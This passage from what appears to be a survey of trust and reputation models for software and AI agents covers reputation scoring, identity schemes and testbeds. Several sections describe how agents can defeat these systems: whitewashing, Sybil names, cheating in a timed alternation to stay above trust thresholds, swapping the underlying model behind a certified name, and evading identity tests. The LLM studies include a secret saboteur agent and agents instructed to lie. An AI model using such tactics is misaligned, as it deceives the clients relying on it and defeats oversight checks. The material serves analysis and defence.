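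An agent with too few past partners to learn from can ask witnesses what their stereotypes predict. But the agent and a witness may see the same feature differently. Taylor and colleagues give the example of two customers who disagree about whether a taxi has suitable storage for suitcases. Their system, POSSTR, compares how the agent and a witness described providers both have seen, and learns to translate the agent's descriptions into the witness's.

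The test used a simulated market with 100 providers and 20 trusters. In each round, every truster hired one provider and every agent had a 5% chance of being replaced by a newcomer, so a provider got only about four dealings on average before it left. Trusters that added stereotypes to their own experience and witness reports earned more than those that did not. When witnesses had to rely on A's description of a provider, the translation preserved the full value of shared stereotypes, much of which was lost without it.

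Stereotypes can rest on coincidence. Suppose A has used three good providers and three bad ones, and can see 20 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with quality. If each feature is as likely to be present as absent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them separates the good providers from the bad ones perfectly, and the tree would split on it. Providers can also copy a feature once they know that trusters favour it, so a feature that takes no effort to display will soon be useless.

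Even an accurate stereotype is unfair to exceptions. In the example above, an excellent uninsured provider needs six flawless dealings to reach an insured stranger's starting score. If A always hires the provider with the highest score, the uninsured one may never get its first job. Burnett and colleagues also show that stereotypes can help an agent detect unwanted bias in other agents' opinions.

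### Judging ability and willingness

Socio-cognitive models of trust look at why an agent might succeed, rather than how often it has. The best-known theory is by Castelfranchi and Falcone. As *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) explains it, agent A trusts agent B with an action if A believes that B is able and willing to do it, and that the action will achieve A's goal.

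A can form beliefs about B's ability and willingness before they first deal with each other. If B owns a van and loses its fee when it delivers late, A has some reason to expect delivery on time. Separating ability from willingness also helps A decide how to handle a doubtful provider, because a bonus may persuade one that is able but unwilling, but won't help if the provider is unable.

Programming an agent to reason about motives is hard, and Debnath and colleagues suggest that language models could do it. In a pilot study, they gave four older models a series of invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The models had to identify each person's goals, judge their willingness, competence and sense of safety, and assess how much trust there was. The first author wrote reference answers for two of the conversations, and each of the five parts of a model's answer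 was graded from 0 to 3 by how well it matched them.

For the first conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 out of 15, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral each scored 12, and Gemma 2 scored 10. GPT-4o also attributed a request to the professor that he never made. The fourth conversation, in which the student had missed a second deadline, was harder. Llama and Mixtral each dropped to 9, and Mixtral got only 1 out of 3 for the level of trust. GPT-4o got 1 out of 3 for safety.

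The study shows that the models could often interpret a conversation the way one particular person did. It did not involve software agents or test whether the models' judgements predicted anyone's behaviour. The models also drew up sensible plans for winning the other person's trust, such as answering warmly and listing one's achievements, but a dishonest provider could follow the same plans.

### Returning under a new name

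An agent with two good dealings and eight bad ones has a beta score of 0.25. If it returns under a new name, which is called whitewashing, it scores 0.5. When agents can change names freely, a low score can't leave an agent worse off than a newcomer, because the agent can start again as one.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much this harms a community. In their model, agents meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. In each period, a share α of the agents leaves and newcomers replace them.

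If names are permanent, agents can cooperate with everyone except those that broke this rule in the previous period, and then cheating does not pay. If names are free, an agent can cheat in every period and come back each time as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established agents sometimes cheat them and they put up with it. In a large population where mistakes are rare, established agents have to cheat a newcomer with probability

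1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

and the average payoff per period is

1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the agents leave in each period, established agents cheat newcomers in 58% of their meetings, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.95. If a fifth leave, the figures are 69% and 0.89.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where agents sometimes cheat by mistake, no other equilibrium does noticeably better than making newcomers pay dues. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats, for example, fails because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period. Dues also reduce total payoffs less than shutting newcomers out does, because a newcomer and the agent that cheats it get a combined payoff of 1, while two agents that refuse to cooperate get nothing.

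In practice, the dues for newcomers can be milder. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when people trade playing cards online, the trader without a reputation sends their cards first.

A community could instead charge an entry fee and treat newcomers well. But a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat from buying new names will also keep out poor, honest agents. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members know that the holder cannot get a second pseudonym, but nobody knows who the holder is.

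For software, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, because a program can be copied for free. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines when reputation alone can discipline an AI agent that has no lasting tie to an accountable owner. Such an agent can take what others have entrusted to it, but it then loses its reputation and has to build a new one. Suppose a good reputation earns an agent $200 a month more than a newcomer would get, and a new one takes a year to build. Cheating then costs the agent about $2,400, so the threat of losing its reputation would not be enough to deter it from taking $10,000 that a client had entrusted to it.

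### Using many names at once

In a Sybil attack, one agent uses several false names at the same time instead of one after another. In the running example, the three honest witnesses outvote W4 and W5, but the owner of W4 needs only two more names to reverse the result.

Even if A gives each unknown witness little weight, many of them together can outweigh A's own experience. Under TRAVOS, a witness that has no record and reports ten failures adds about a quarter of a good dealing and three quarters of a bad one to A's counts. One hundred such witnesses would lower A's own score for B from 0.75 to 0.27. If A ignored all unknown witnesses, it could not learn from honest newcomers.

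Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved that agents cannot reliably solve this problem among themselves. Without a trusted authority, A can test whether two names belong to different parties only by setting a task that one party could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a hard puzzle. This has several weaknesses:

- An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can pass as 100 agents.
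- If A does not test all the names at the same moment, the attacker can reuse its computer for one name after another, without limit.
- If A accepts any name that q accepted agents vouch for, q colluding agents can bring in as many false names as they like.

A certifying authority can stop a Sybil attack, but only if it gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. The survey found that about half of the published papers either proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it.

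### What an identity scheme establishes

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed identity scheme for AI agents, built on internet domain names (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, 2026). A registration authority checks that the applicant controls a domain, such as support.example.com. It then issues one certificate for the domain and another for the particular version of the agent, and enters the registration in a public log that shows any later tampering.

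The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, with supporting statements from Cloudflare, Cisco and Salesforce. The specifications are still drafts. The April version is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force and expires on 15 October 2026.

Courtney and colleagues say that the authority answers the question "Who are you?" and does not judge whether an agent behaves well. They leave audits and reputation scores to other organisations. The Agent Name Service likewise lets each application decide what another agent may do, according to the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

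Controlling a domain does not prove which company is behind it, so a fraudster could register an address that closely resembles a supplier's. One owner can also register many addresses. An agent may add its owner's Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organisations, and a rating service could then combine the records of all the agents that share it. But the code is optional, and an owner planning to whitewash would leave it out. A truster can respond by entrusting less to agents that do not give one, which is another way of making newcomers start at a disadvantage.

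### Cheating after earning a good record

An agent can also keep its name and exploit the record attached to it. Suppose B serves A well 100 times and then starts to fail every time. The table compares the plain beta score with one that uses a forgetting factor of 0.9:

| Failures since the change | Plain beta score | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
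| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

The plain score falls below 0.5 only at the 101st failure. Some later models are also not designed for such a change in behaviour. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) notes that HABIT, a successor to TRAVOS, assumes that an agent's behaviour never changes.

Forgetting also erases old offences. If B behaves well again after ten failures, forgetting brings its score back above 0.5 after three good dealings and above 0.8 after fifteen. A could make recovery slower, as MiniRep does, but this also punishes honest providers that had a run of bad luck. If agents can easily change names, A cannot make recovery much slower, because B would do better to start again as a newcomer.

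An agent that knows the rule can alternate between good and bad behaviour indefinitely. Suppose A uses the same forgetting factor and hires B while B's score is at least 0.7. B can cheat in every fifth dealing and keep its score between 0.71 and 0.78. If B cheats only on jobs worth ten times as much as the others, it can cheat on 71% of the money unless A weights each dealing by its value. Change detection like TAUCA's could react to a sudden change in behaviour, but it measures change against an average, which soon comes to reflect a steady alternation.

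### A new model behind an old name

An agent that runs on a language model can change completely while keeping the same name and owner. Courtney and colleagues describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its certificate stays valid and its address still works, but the auditors never saw the software that is now running. A new prompt can be enough to change an agent, as in the experiments with RAPS, where truthful agents began to lie after being instructed to.

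ANS requires a new version number and certificate for every change to an agent's software. These show which version the owner declared, but Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is running to future work, so an owner could change the model without declaring it.

ANS lets a rating service attach reputation to the domain, so an agent's record carries over when it declares a new version. The new version then starts with a record based on the behaviour of earlier ones. If the record were attached to the version instead, a good agent would lose its record after every small repair, and a bad agent could escape its record by releasing an update.

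A could compromise by keeping part of the record. Suppose the old version had 90 good dealings and 10 bad ones, and the new version fails ten times in a row. With the full record, it still scores 0.81. If A had cut the old counts to a tenth when the version changed, the score would have started at 0.83 and would now be 0.45.

A could also test whether the agent has really changed, but language models vary even when nobody has altered them. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) notes that a language model keeps no state between queries, so an agent's continuity depends on added memory, and that the same query can produce inconsistent answers. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) therefore proposes first running the same agent in two separate sessions to see how much it varies when nothing has changed. The tester then replaces the underlying model, keeps everything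 else the same, and counts a difference as a change in the agent's identity only if it is larger than that variation. The method also compares what an agent promises with what it does under pressure, since an agent running on a new model may repeat its earlier commitments and then break them.

This procedure suits an owner that is about to switch models. A client does not know when a switch will happen, so it would have to repeat its tests regularly. A provider that recognised the tests could also answer them with the old model.

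## From trust scores to the choice of a partner

Once A has a trust score for B and for each of B's rivals, it can hire the provider with the highest score. Yu and colleagues call this the greedy approach, and most trust models use it. But hiring a provider also gives A new evidence about that provider and adds to the provider's workload. A can also change how a provider behaves by watching it or paying it differently, and a score based on past dealings doesn't account for that.

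### Trying unfamiliar providers

Suppose a newcomer, C, competes with B. B scores 0.75 from A's own two dealings with it, and C starts at 0.5. If A always hires the highest scorer, it won't find out whether C is better unless B starts to fail. Hoogendoorn, Jaffry and Treur (2010), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Adaptive Trust-Based Decision Making in Dynamic Environments*, warn that relying on the single most trusted option can leave an agent short of information. A could hire at random now and then, as ACT does, but it would waste some jobs on providers it already knows are bad.

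Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, estimate how much A could gain by learning a provider's true quality. This knowledge is useful only if it would change A's choice, so A proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many possible values for each provider's quality from its current beliefs.
2. It averages these values and ranks the providers. Call the first one the favourite and the second one the runner-up.
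3. It works out the gain for each value drawn. For the favourite, this is how far the value falls below the runner-up's average. For any other provider, it is how far the value rises above the favourite's average. If the value would not change A's choice, the gain is zero.
4. It adds each provider's average gain to its average quality and hires the provider with the highest total.

If A uses only its own record, C's average gain is (1 − 0.75)²/2, or 0.03, which brings its total to 0.53. B's total is 0.77, so A stays with B. But if A pools all five testimonies, B's score drops to 0.52 and its total to 0.54, while C's total rises to 0.62, so A tries C. Under this rule, an agent prefers a complete stranger to a well-known provider only if the known provider scores below about 0.59.

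The rule only approximates the best sequence of choices, which is usually impossible to work out exactly. It assumes that one dealing reveals a provider's true quality, which makes exploring look too attractive. In this example it also counts the gain only once, which makes exploring look less attractive to a truster that expects many more dealings. If A counted the gain for each of 20 later dealings, it would try C even based on its own record.

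Teacy and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market where agents appraise paintings and can buy opinions from each other. An appraisal earned 100, and an opinion cost 10. Besides the competitors, the market contained 40 agents that only sold opinions, only five of them very accurate. After 100 rounds, the method had earned more than 1.6 times as much as any other strategy, including the winner of two international competitions. A version that used the same model of the other agents but ignored the value of information came tenth out of eleven.

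Exploration was a large advantage in this market. When accurate sellers were as common as mediocre ones, the method did about as well as the previous winner. The opinion sellers also never changed their behaviour, so A had no need to keep exploring after it found the good ones.

For providers that do change, Hoogendoorn and colleagues link exploration to the amount of change. According to Yu and colleagues, the truster keeps a long-term and a short-term trust score for each provider and averages the differences between the two. If the average is zero, it hires the provider with the highest score. Otherwise, it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the providers' scores and on the level of exploration, which is based on the changes. In the earlier example, where a provider fails five times after 100 good dealings, the beta scores with and without forgetting differ by 0.36, which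 would make A explore more. However, if both scores come only from A's own dealings, A will not notice when a provider it has stopped hiring improves.

### When everyone picks the same provider

Yu points out that greedy and exploratory methods both end up hiring the known provider with the best reputation. This makes sense for one truster, but a provider may not cope if hundreds of trusters choose it at once. Most trust models assume that a provider can handle any number of requests without getting slower or worse.

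Yu and colleagues dropped this assumption in a simulation with 1,000 trusters and 200 trustees. Half of the trustees were honest and gave correct results 90% of the time, while the other half did so 10% of the time. These rates never changed. In each of 500 time steps, every truster needed one job done. It chose a trustee at random 15% of the time, and otherwise chose the trustee it knew with the highest trust score. A trustee could complete ten jobs per step, and a job that took longer than three steps counted as a failure, however good the result.

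The 100 honest trustees could complete 1,000 jobs per step, exactly the number requested, so they could have served everyone if the trusters had spread their requests evenly among them. But the honest trustees' reputations fluctuated around an average of 0.53, far below their true reliability of 0.9.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to a cycle. A trustee with a low or average reputation gets few requests, mostly from trusters that are exploring. It completes them on time, so its reputation rises and more trusters choose it. Eventually it gets more requests than it can handle, misses deadlines and receives bad ratings. Trusters then choose other trustees, and the cycle starts again. In the extreme case, all 850 or so trusters that are not exploring would choose the same trustee in one step. It could complete only 30 of their jobs before the deadline, so about 820 would fail.

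In a second version, trustees dropped jobs that had passed their deadline and told the trusters. This avoided wasted work, but the trustees' average reputation fell further, to 0.43. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to bad ratings arriving sooner, which also shortened the cycle. A low score can therefore mean a provider is unreliable or too popular, and the truster can't tell which from the score alone.

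A truster could allow for a provider's workload. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier rule called Global Considerations, which makes the chance of choosing a provider proportional to its reputation but reduces that chance when the provider has more work than it can do. If a provider with a reputation of 0.9 can complete 10 jobs and has received 30, the rule multiplies 0.9 by 10/30 to get 0.3. A provider with a reputation of 0.6 and time to spare keeps its 0.6 and is twice as likely to get the next job.

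Yu proposes two other methods. SWORD is a central broker that distributes jobs among reputable trustees according to their reputations and current workloads. DRAFT needs no broker, because each trustee decides which requests to accept. In the simulation above, a trustee could refuse any request that would bring its queue above 30 jobs. An immediate refusal lets the truster try another trustee before the deadline, instead of learning three steps later that the first has dropped the job. Refusing protects the trustee's reputation only if trusters don't rate a refusal as a failure.

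Yu tested SWORD in simulated crowdsourcing markets and DRAFT in open markets without a central authority. Both produced significantly higher social welfare, the combined benefit to all agents, than existing ways of choosing partners. Yu also showed mathematically that adjusting a single setting brings social welfare closer to the best possible level. But according to Yu and colleagues, SWORD does not scale well or show trusters how it makes its decisions. They still considered the overload problem open in 2013, after both methods had appeared.

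### Monitoring a provider or changing its pay

Looking for a better provider does not help much when few agents stay long enough to build up a record. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that a truster can instead give an unfamiliar provider a reason to work well. In their model, the provider chooses between high and low effort, and the truster can see that choice only if it pays for monitoring.

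In their simulations, success is worth 12 to the truster, failure costs it 1, and monitoring costs 2. High effort costs the provider 2 and low effort costs it 1, and the provider wants to earn at least 1 on top of its costs. Suppose B succeeds three times in four with high effort and once in four with low effort:

| A's terms | B's effort | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 whatever happens | Low | −0.75 |
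| Pay 3.5 for success and 1.5 for failure | High | 5.75 |
| Monitor B, and pay 3 for high effort or 2 for low | High | 3.75 |

With a fixed payment, B saves 1 by making less effort. To remove this temptation, A has to pay at least 2 more for success than for failure, because high effort costs B 1 more and raises its chance of success by one half. (At exactly 2, B earns the same either way, so A would add a little more.)

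Payment by results works better than monitoring here, but A can set the right payments only if it knows how often B succeeds at each level of effort, and it has to monitor B to learn this. A therefore first estimates how much one more good or bad result would change its expected gain from the next dealing. If the change is larger than the cost of monitoring, it monitors B.

B's reputation can provide part of the incentive. Burnett and colleagues assume that a provider with a lower reputation has to charge less to compete. Suppose the best rival has a reputation of 0.8 and charges 1 above its costs. B, with a reputation of 0.75, can then charge 0.8 above its own costs. If B does A's job well, its reputation rises to 0.8 and it can charge 1 above costs. If it fails, its reputation falls to 0.6 and it can charge only 0.5 above costs. Success with A lets B charge 0.5 more for its next job than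 failure would, so A can reduce the difference between its own payments for success and failure from 2 to 1.5. This works only if B's other potential customers hear about the result.

Burnett and colleagues ran simulations with 40 trusters and 500 providers, in temporary groups of ten that lasted five rounds. Trusters that relied on trust scores and fixed payments gained 1.8 per transaction on average. Those that paid by results without monitoring gained almost nothing, because they could not learn how effort affected success. Adding monitoring raised the gain to about 2.4, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. Trusters monitored less as they learned more, but never stopped because new providers kept arriving.

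These results depend on providers being honest about their costs, since a provider that exaggerated them could demand higher payments. Incentives work only if more effort improves the result. In the simulations, one type of provider performed at random however much effort it made, and a truster should avoid such a provider or not delegate the job at all. With a fixed payment of 3, A does better not to hire B if A expects B to succeed less than 31% of the time.

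### Trust scores in negotiations between language models

An agent may have an accurate trust score and still fail to act on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, 2026) studied this using language models that negotiated in groups of five. Each group had 15 rounds to settle five issues about a project, such as its budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent, the saboteur, secretly tried to make the talks fail. Some honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than the minimum they could accept.

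The same five agents played 20 games in a row. They kept no transcripts from earlier games, only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. They updated these scores after every game in one of three ways:

- **Beta score.** The model counts each agent's good and bad actions, such as a compromise that another agent confirms or an unexplained change of position. A program turns the counts into shares that add up to 1, so that each game counts as one dealing, and updates a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
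- **Rubric.** The model rates each agent on five fixed measures, including how often it voted against a deal that failed by a single vote.
- **Free judgement.** The model chooses its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues focused on two older models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. They counted a set of scores as correct if the saboteur scored lower than every honest agent. In games with two hard bargainers, the beta scores were correct 90% to 95% of the time with both models. Free judgement was correct 98% of the time with Gemini but only 75% to 89% with Grok. The rubric was correct over 95% of the time with Grok but only 74% to 77% with Gemini.

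The beta score was therefore the most dependable method, but the saboteur stood out mainly because the honest agents scored high, at 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, because the models recorded little evidence against it. An agent that distrusted only agents with very low scores would have missed the saboteur.

The scores alone did not reliably lead to more agreements. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. "Instructions" means that the agents also received advice on how to use the scores when they made proposals and voted:

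| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Beta scores | Beta scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two | 47.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 46.5 |
| Gemini, one | 36.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 33.5 |
| Grok, two | 41.5 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok, one | 45.5 | 35.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |

Without instructions, none of the three scoring methods produced a statistically significant increase. With instructions, the beta score raised Grok's agreement rate by 23 points in games with one hard bargainer. With random scores and the same instructions, it rose by 10 points, which could be due to chance, but the instructions may have helped by themselves.

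A further test shows that the agents had useful scores but did not use them well. Sarker and colleagues took the beta scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. In games with one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 66%.

Many negotiations failed by one vote. A deal could survive one rejection, but the saboteur usually voted no, so a second no from a hard bargainer would block it. In games with two hard bargainers, a deal that every honest agent could have accepted was blocked this way in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it recognised that its own vote was decisive.

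The instructions helped Grok's hard bargainers draw the right conclusion and accept a deal more often, reasoning that the saboteur would keep blocking. Gemini's agents ignored or overrode their trust scores in at least 74% of these decisive rejections, so the instructions had little effect on them. All the agents judged one another from the public record of the talks, so the study does not show how they would handle false testimony.

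### Explaining the choice to a user

A person who hires through a software agent may want to know why the agent chose one provider over another. Nunes and colleagues describe a method that generates explanations from the numbers behind a reputation score. It expresses the score as a weighted combination of qualities, then looks for the qualities that decided the comparison. One technique it adapts finds the smallest set of qualities that explains why one option lost to another.

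The truster in a hurry from the earlier example gives the deadline a weight of 0.6, and B gets an overall score of only 0.57 because it is often late. Another provider, D, scores 0.8 for the deadline and 0.6 for everything else, for an overall score of 0.72. The agent can explain that it chose D because D is more likely to deliver on time, although B is better in every other respect. A user who isn't in a hurry can then see that the choice doesn't suit them.

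Nunes and colleagues also adapted the method to FIRE and TRAVOS, so explanations can use details specific to each model. In a study with 30 people, participants judged providers about as well from the explanations as from detailed trust scores, even though the explanations contained less information. They preferred the scores, which were shown in a table, while the explanations were written in sentences. Explanations that revealed how the model worked were less persuasive than the scores. That may be an advantage, because Bilgic and Mooney had earlier found that persuasive explanations can lead people to overrate what a system recommends.

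## How trust models are tested and compared

Researchers have judged trust models by different standards. Haghpanah and desJardins measured how far PRep's estimates were from the truth, Huynh and colleagues measured how much FIRE's customers gained, and Yu measured how much work ACT gave to colluders. According to Yu and colleagues, two of the most common measures are the accuracy of the estimates and the average gain of individual trusters.

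These two measures can rank models differently. Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time and its rival D 70%. One model scores them 0.72 and 0.74, and another scores them 0.5 and 0.4. The first model's average error is only 0.06, against 0.3 for the second, but its scores lead A to hire D, the worse provider. With the second model, A still hires B if it simply picks the highest scorer, but it would hire neither if it required a score of at least 0.6.

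Another measure is how well a model tells liars from honest witnesses. Counting the liars it catches is not enough, since a filter that accuses everyone catches them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Matthews's correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of mistake:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of liars the model catches and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of honest witnesses it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags as liars. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. In the running example, the quantile filter caught both liars but also dropped W2, which gives 0.67. When W3 lied too, the coefficient fell to −0.41. The coefficient treats every mistake alike, even though losing W2 lowered B's score only from 0.78 to 0.73, while keeping W5 as the sole witness lowered it to 0.17.

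### The ART testbed

Researchers built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed so that people could compare their trust models on equal terms. Its agents are art appraisers who compete for clients. *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)* (Carbo and Molina-Lopez, 2010) describes how agents are paid for each painting they appraise. An agent can buy another agent's opinion of a painting or, for a tenth of the price, a report on how good another appraiser is. The sellers may lie about either. The most accurate appraisers get more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

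Agents need each other because each knows some artistic periods better than others. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, give the typical error of an honest opinion as a share of the painting's value:

error = s + 0.5/C

Here s measures the agent's ignorance of the period, from 0.1 to 1, and C is the amount it spends on forming the opinion. If both spend 10, an expert has a typical error of 15% and the most ignorant agent has one of 105%. If the ignorant agent then buys the expert's opinion and weights each opinion by 1/error², the expert's opinion gets 98% of the weight and the combined error is also about 15%.

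Teacy and colleagues' agent, IAM, won the first competition in 2006. It didn't know the other agents' errors, so it kept a table of probabilities for every combination of ignorance and spending, and updated the table once it learned a painting's true value. It also discarded agents whose recent errors were too large for even the worst honest appraiser. That test is lenient. The worst honest appraiser has a typical error of 150%, so a liar that valued every painting at zero would always be off by 100% and would always pass. IAM would treat it as a bad appraiser and give its opinions little weight.

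IAM, an agent built by researchers at the University of Southampton, beat its closest rival in the 2006 final by about 28%. The university reported that its agent won again in 2007, by 50% in larger games. In 2008 the organisers let the agents' expertise change during a game, and an agent called uno2008 won.

The victories are limited evidence about trust models. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2006 winner did not use other agents' reports about appraisers at all. Those reports are the testimony in ART, while the opinions on paintings are the service. The winner probably did not need testimony because games had only five agents and each painting's true value soon became known, so an agent could quickly learn from its own purchases whom to trust.

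Carbo and Molina-Lopez also distinguish an agent's trust model, which it uses to form its opinion of others, from its trust strategy, which it uses to decide how to act on that opinion. To enter their model in ART, they had to add rules for when to buy opinions, when to answer requests and how much to spend. An agent's final balance depends on both the model and the strategy, so a good spending policy can make up for a mediocre trust model.

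The rankings also depended on the opponents. Carbo and Molina (2015), in *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, replayed the competitions with a new rule. After each game, a copy of the winner replaced the agent that had earned least. In all three years the official winner won the first game but lost its lead as copies of it multiplied:

| Year | Agents per game | Winner of the competition | Agents at the end of the replay |
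|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5 | IAM | 5 joey |
| 2007 | 16 | IAM2 | 10–11 artgente, 5–6 IAM2 |
| 2008 | 11 | uno2008 | 7–8 connected, 3–4 uno2008 |

Artgente had come only sixth in 2007, and blizzard, which had come third, was the fourth agent to drop out of the replay. Carbo and Molina conclude that IAM2 and uno2008 do well among varied opponents but badly against copies of themselves, which matters because a market may well contain many copies of a successful agent. The replays also left out the simple dummy agents the organisers had added to the 2007 and 2008 games. Without them, the 2007 competitors earned much less, which suggests that some of the official earnings came from exploiting easy opponents.

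### Why researchers kept building their own simulators

ART did not suit many of the models it was meant to compare. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the beta reputation system, TRAVOS and Zhang and Cohen's personalised approach, which are all designed for good-or-bad ratings from witnesses that neither pay nor earn anything by testifying. Simplifying ART or making the models more complicated would have changed what they were testing. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, wanted to study sellers that are honest in small sales and cheat in large ones, which is impossible in ART because every transaction has the same price. ART's agents are also both buyers and sellers, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a seller's tactics.

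Yu and colleagues add that ART mainly tests how models handle biased testimony, which is one problem among several. They surveyed papers from three leading conferences (AAAI, AAMAS and IJCAI) between 2002 and 2012. They found that over 80% of the papers used simulations to assess their models, and that researchers were still building their own simulations.

In a simulation, the researcher knows which agents are lying and can change how many there are or what they do. But the researcher also chooses the attack, and can easily choose one that the model handles well. The witnesses in the tests of PRep, for instance, distorted their reports in exactly the way PRep assumes. Kerr and Cohen similarly complain that in many simulations, dishonest sellers either behave consistently or cheat at random, with no plan for defeating the system.

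Some studies test trust models on ratings from real platforms, where users behave in ways that researchers might not think to simulate. Yu and colleagues list studies that used data from the review site Epinions, the film network FilmTrust, and the auction sites eBay and Allegro. Because these ratings have already been given, researchers can't see how users would have reacted to a different trust model. Researchers also seldom know which ratings were lies. They can instead test whether a model predicts the next rating, as Wang, Hang and Singh did with Amazon sellers, but if some of those ratings are false, a model can score well by predicting them.

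Yu and colleagues recommend using both methods, but note that companies are reluctant to release data because of privacy and trade secrets. Some tests already combine the two. Abdel Wahab and colleagues added simulated attackers to ratings from Epinions, so the honest users were realistic but the attackers were not. The rating competitions that Sun and Liu describe instead invited real people to attack product scores with false accounts.

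### Two comparisons with opposite results

In 2008, Zhang and colleagues tested TRAVOS, the personalised approach and the beta reputation system with its quantile filter in the same simulated market. The market had six sellers and 90 buyers, who also served as witnesses. Two sellers never cheated, two cheated in a quarter of their sales and two cheated in half. Each day for 60 days, six buyers left and six joined. The researchers varied the share of buyers that lied from 20% to 80% and measured how well each method detected the liars, how many purchases succeeded and how much profit the buyers made.

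The personalised approach detected liars best, whatever share of buyers lied, and TRAVOS came second. When half the buyers lied, the beta system's filter was close to guessing. It eventually labelled nearly everyone dishonest, because an honest seller's pooled score settled near 0.5, far from both the honest reports and the false ones. When more than half lied, the filter was much worse than guessing. Success rates and profits followed a similar pattern.

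The ranking of the models depended on the test conditions. With 30% liars, the beta system did much better than TRAVOS for the first ten days, when buyers had little experience to check witnesses against. After about 30 days it fell behind, partly because its filter had begun to reject honest buyers. For example, a seller with 500 good ratings and no bad ones has a score of 0.998. A buyer who contributed three of those ratings has a beta curve with 99% of its area below 0.9975, so the filter rejects that buyer as too negative, even though all three ratings were good. When sellers were honest at first and then cheated, TRAVOS became little better than guessing at detecting liars.

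The comparison somewhat favoured the personalised approach. Zhang and Cohen are among its inventors, and the researchers chose the weight for the private score that gave the best results, though they tuned TRAVOS's bands in the same way. The approach did worse when 40% of buyers lied, because it still gave some weight to the majority's view. When more than 50% lied, it used only private scores, but a real truster would not know when to make that switch.

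The following year, Kerr and Cohen reversed the set-up. All their buyers rated honestly and shared every rating, but some sellers set out to defeat the trust model. The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used one of these attacks:

- **Reputation lag.** The seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 and then opens a new account. Buyers discover each fraud only after 14 days, so most of the cheating is over before any warning appears.
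- **Re-entry.** The seller cheats from the start and keeps replacing its accounts.
- **Value imbalance.** The seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones.
- **Proliferation.** The seller delivers what it sells but offers each product through many accounts. If one honest rival offers the product once and the attacker offers it nine times, a buyer that knows none of them has a 90% chance of picking the attacker.

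Besides the beta system, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's model, Kerr and Cohen tested a model by Tran and Cohen, in which buyers use only their own experience, and their own Basic Trunits. In Basic Trunits, a seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale, and loses them if it cheats. The table shows an attacker's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run:

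| Seller's behaviour | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| All except proliferation | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

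Random cheating, the usual test, earned sellers less than honesty under four of the five models. Re-entry and proliferation earned them at least twice as much as honesty under all five. In the last row, sellers ran the other three attacks at once through separate accounts. They did not need to know which trust model was in use, because accounts whose attack failed made no sales.

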